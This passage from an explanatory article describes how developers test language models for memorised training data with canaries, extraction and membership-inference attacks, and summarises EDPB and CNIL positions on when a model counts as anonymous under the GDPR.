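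1. Choose a format for the canaries and fill in the random part. Strings quite unlike the rest of the data approximate the worst case, while strings that resemble it give a better idea of the average.
2. Insert some canaries once and others tens or hundreds of times. Set aside more canaries of the same format as controls.
3. Train the model exactly as for release, with the same data, optimiser, settings and number of steps.
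4. Measure the exposure of each canary and plot it against the number of copies.
5. Attempt extraction with the access that an attacker would have. Run the same attack on the controls, and run extraction tests on real training text alongside matched text that the model has not seen.

The plot shows how many copies a secret needs before the model starts to reveal it. A developer can then remove text that occurs more often than that, reduce the number of passes over sensitive sources, or add clipping and noise. After any of these changes, the developer has to train a new model and repeat the test.

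A test that extracts no secrets only limits how high the leakage rate is likely to be. If an attacker extracts none of 1,000 canaries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be 300 letters in a collection of 100,000. This estimate holds only for secrets that resemble the canaries, as OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment showed. A stronger attack might also succeed where the tested ones failed.

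A test can, however, disprove a claimed guarantee. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If an attack catches 20% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, then ε is at least 3.0, assuming there are enough canaries to measure both rates reliably. A developer who had claimed an ε of 2 would know there was a fault, such as a bug in the clipping or duplicates in the data. Failed attacks, however many, cannot prove that ε is 2, because that requires both a mathematical proof about the training procedure and software that implements the procedure correctly.

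### What European regulators require

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to a model that counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national data-protection authorities, set out its position on model anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), after a request from the Irish authority.

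The board rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Personal information may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or by accident, is also insignificant.

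Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The authorities decide case by case and may expect tougher testing of a public model than of one only a few employees can use. Among training methods, the board gives particular weight to techniques such as differential privacy, but it sets no maximum for ε. It also states that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

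In its opinion, the board lists the ratio of training data to parameters, along with an analysis of how that ratio affects the model, among the items a developer's documentation may include, but it adds that no item on the list is conclusive. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed to meet its GDPR obligations.

The French authority, CNIL, gives more practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It treats having many parameters relative to the data as a warning sign of memorisation, along with rare records, duplicates and fine-tuning on personal data. But a model with none of these signs may still have memorised some data, and CNIL expects developers to run attack tests in most cases. Through a project called *PANAME*, CNIL and three partners are developing a software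 library to standardise such tests.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Under the draft's three criteria for anonymous data, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to other information about the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from the data. If the data fail a criterion, the developer has to analyse the risk further before treating them as anonymous.

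For the third criterion, the board suggests a test very close to the definition of differential privacy. The tester produces one version of the data or model with a person's records and another without them, then compares what each reveals about that person. An inference that works equally well with both comes from general patterns and does not count against anonymity, while one that works only with the first depends on that person's records. The draft gives no threshold for an acceptable difference in probability, so a developer can't simply convert the legal standard into a value of ε.

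The draft also counts an attack as successful if it works against only one person, provided the attacker can tell with enough confidence which result is correct. Membership inference alone can count as a successful attack.

In separate guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) lists deduplication among the ways to limit memorisation. Developers whose scraped data accidentally include sensitive information, such as details of health or political opinions, may have to delete that information when they find it. They may also have to test the model's resistance to privacy attacks, filter its output and keep monitoring it after release. The board notes that personal data is hard to remove from a model after training.
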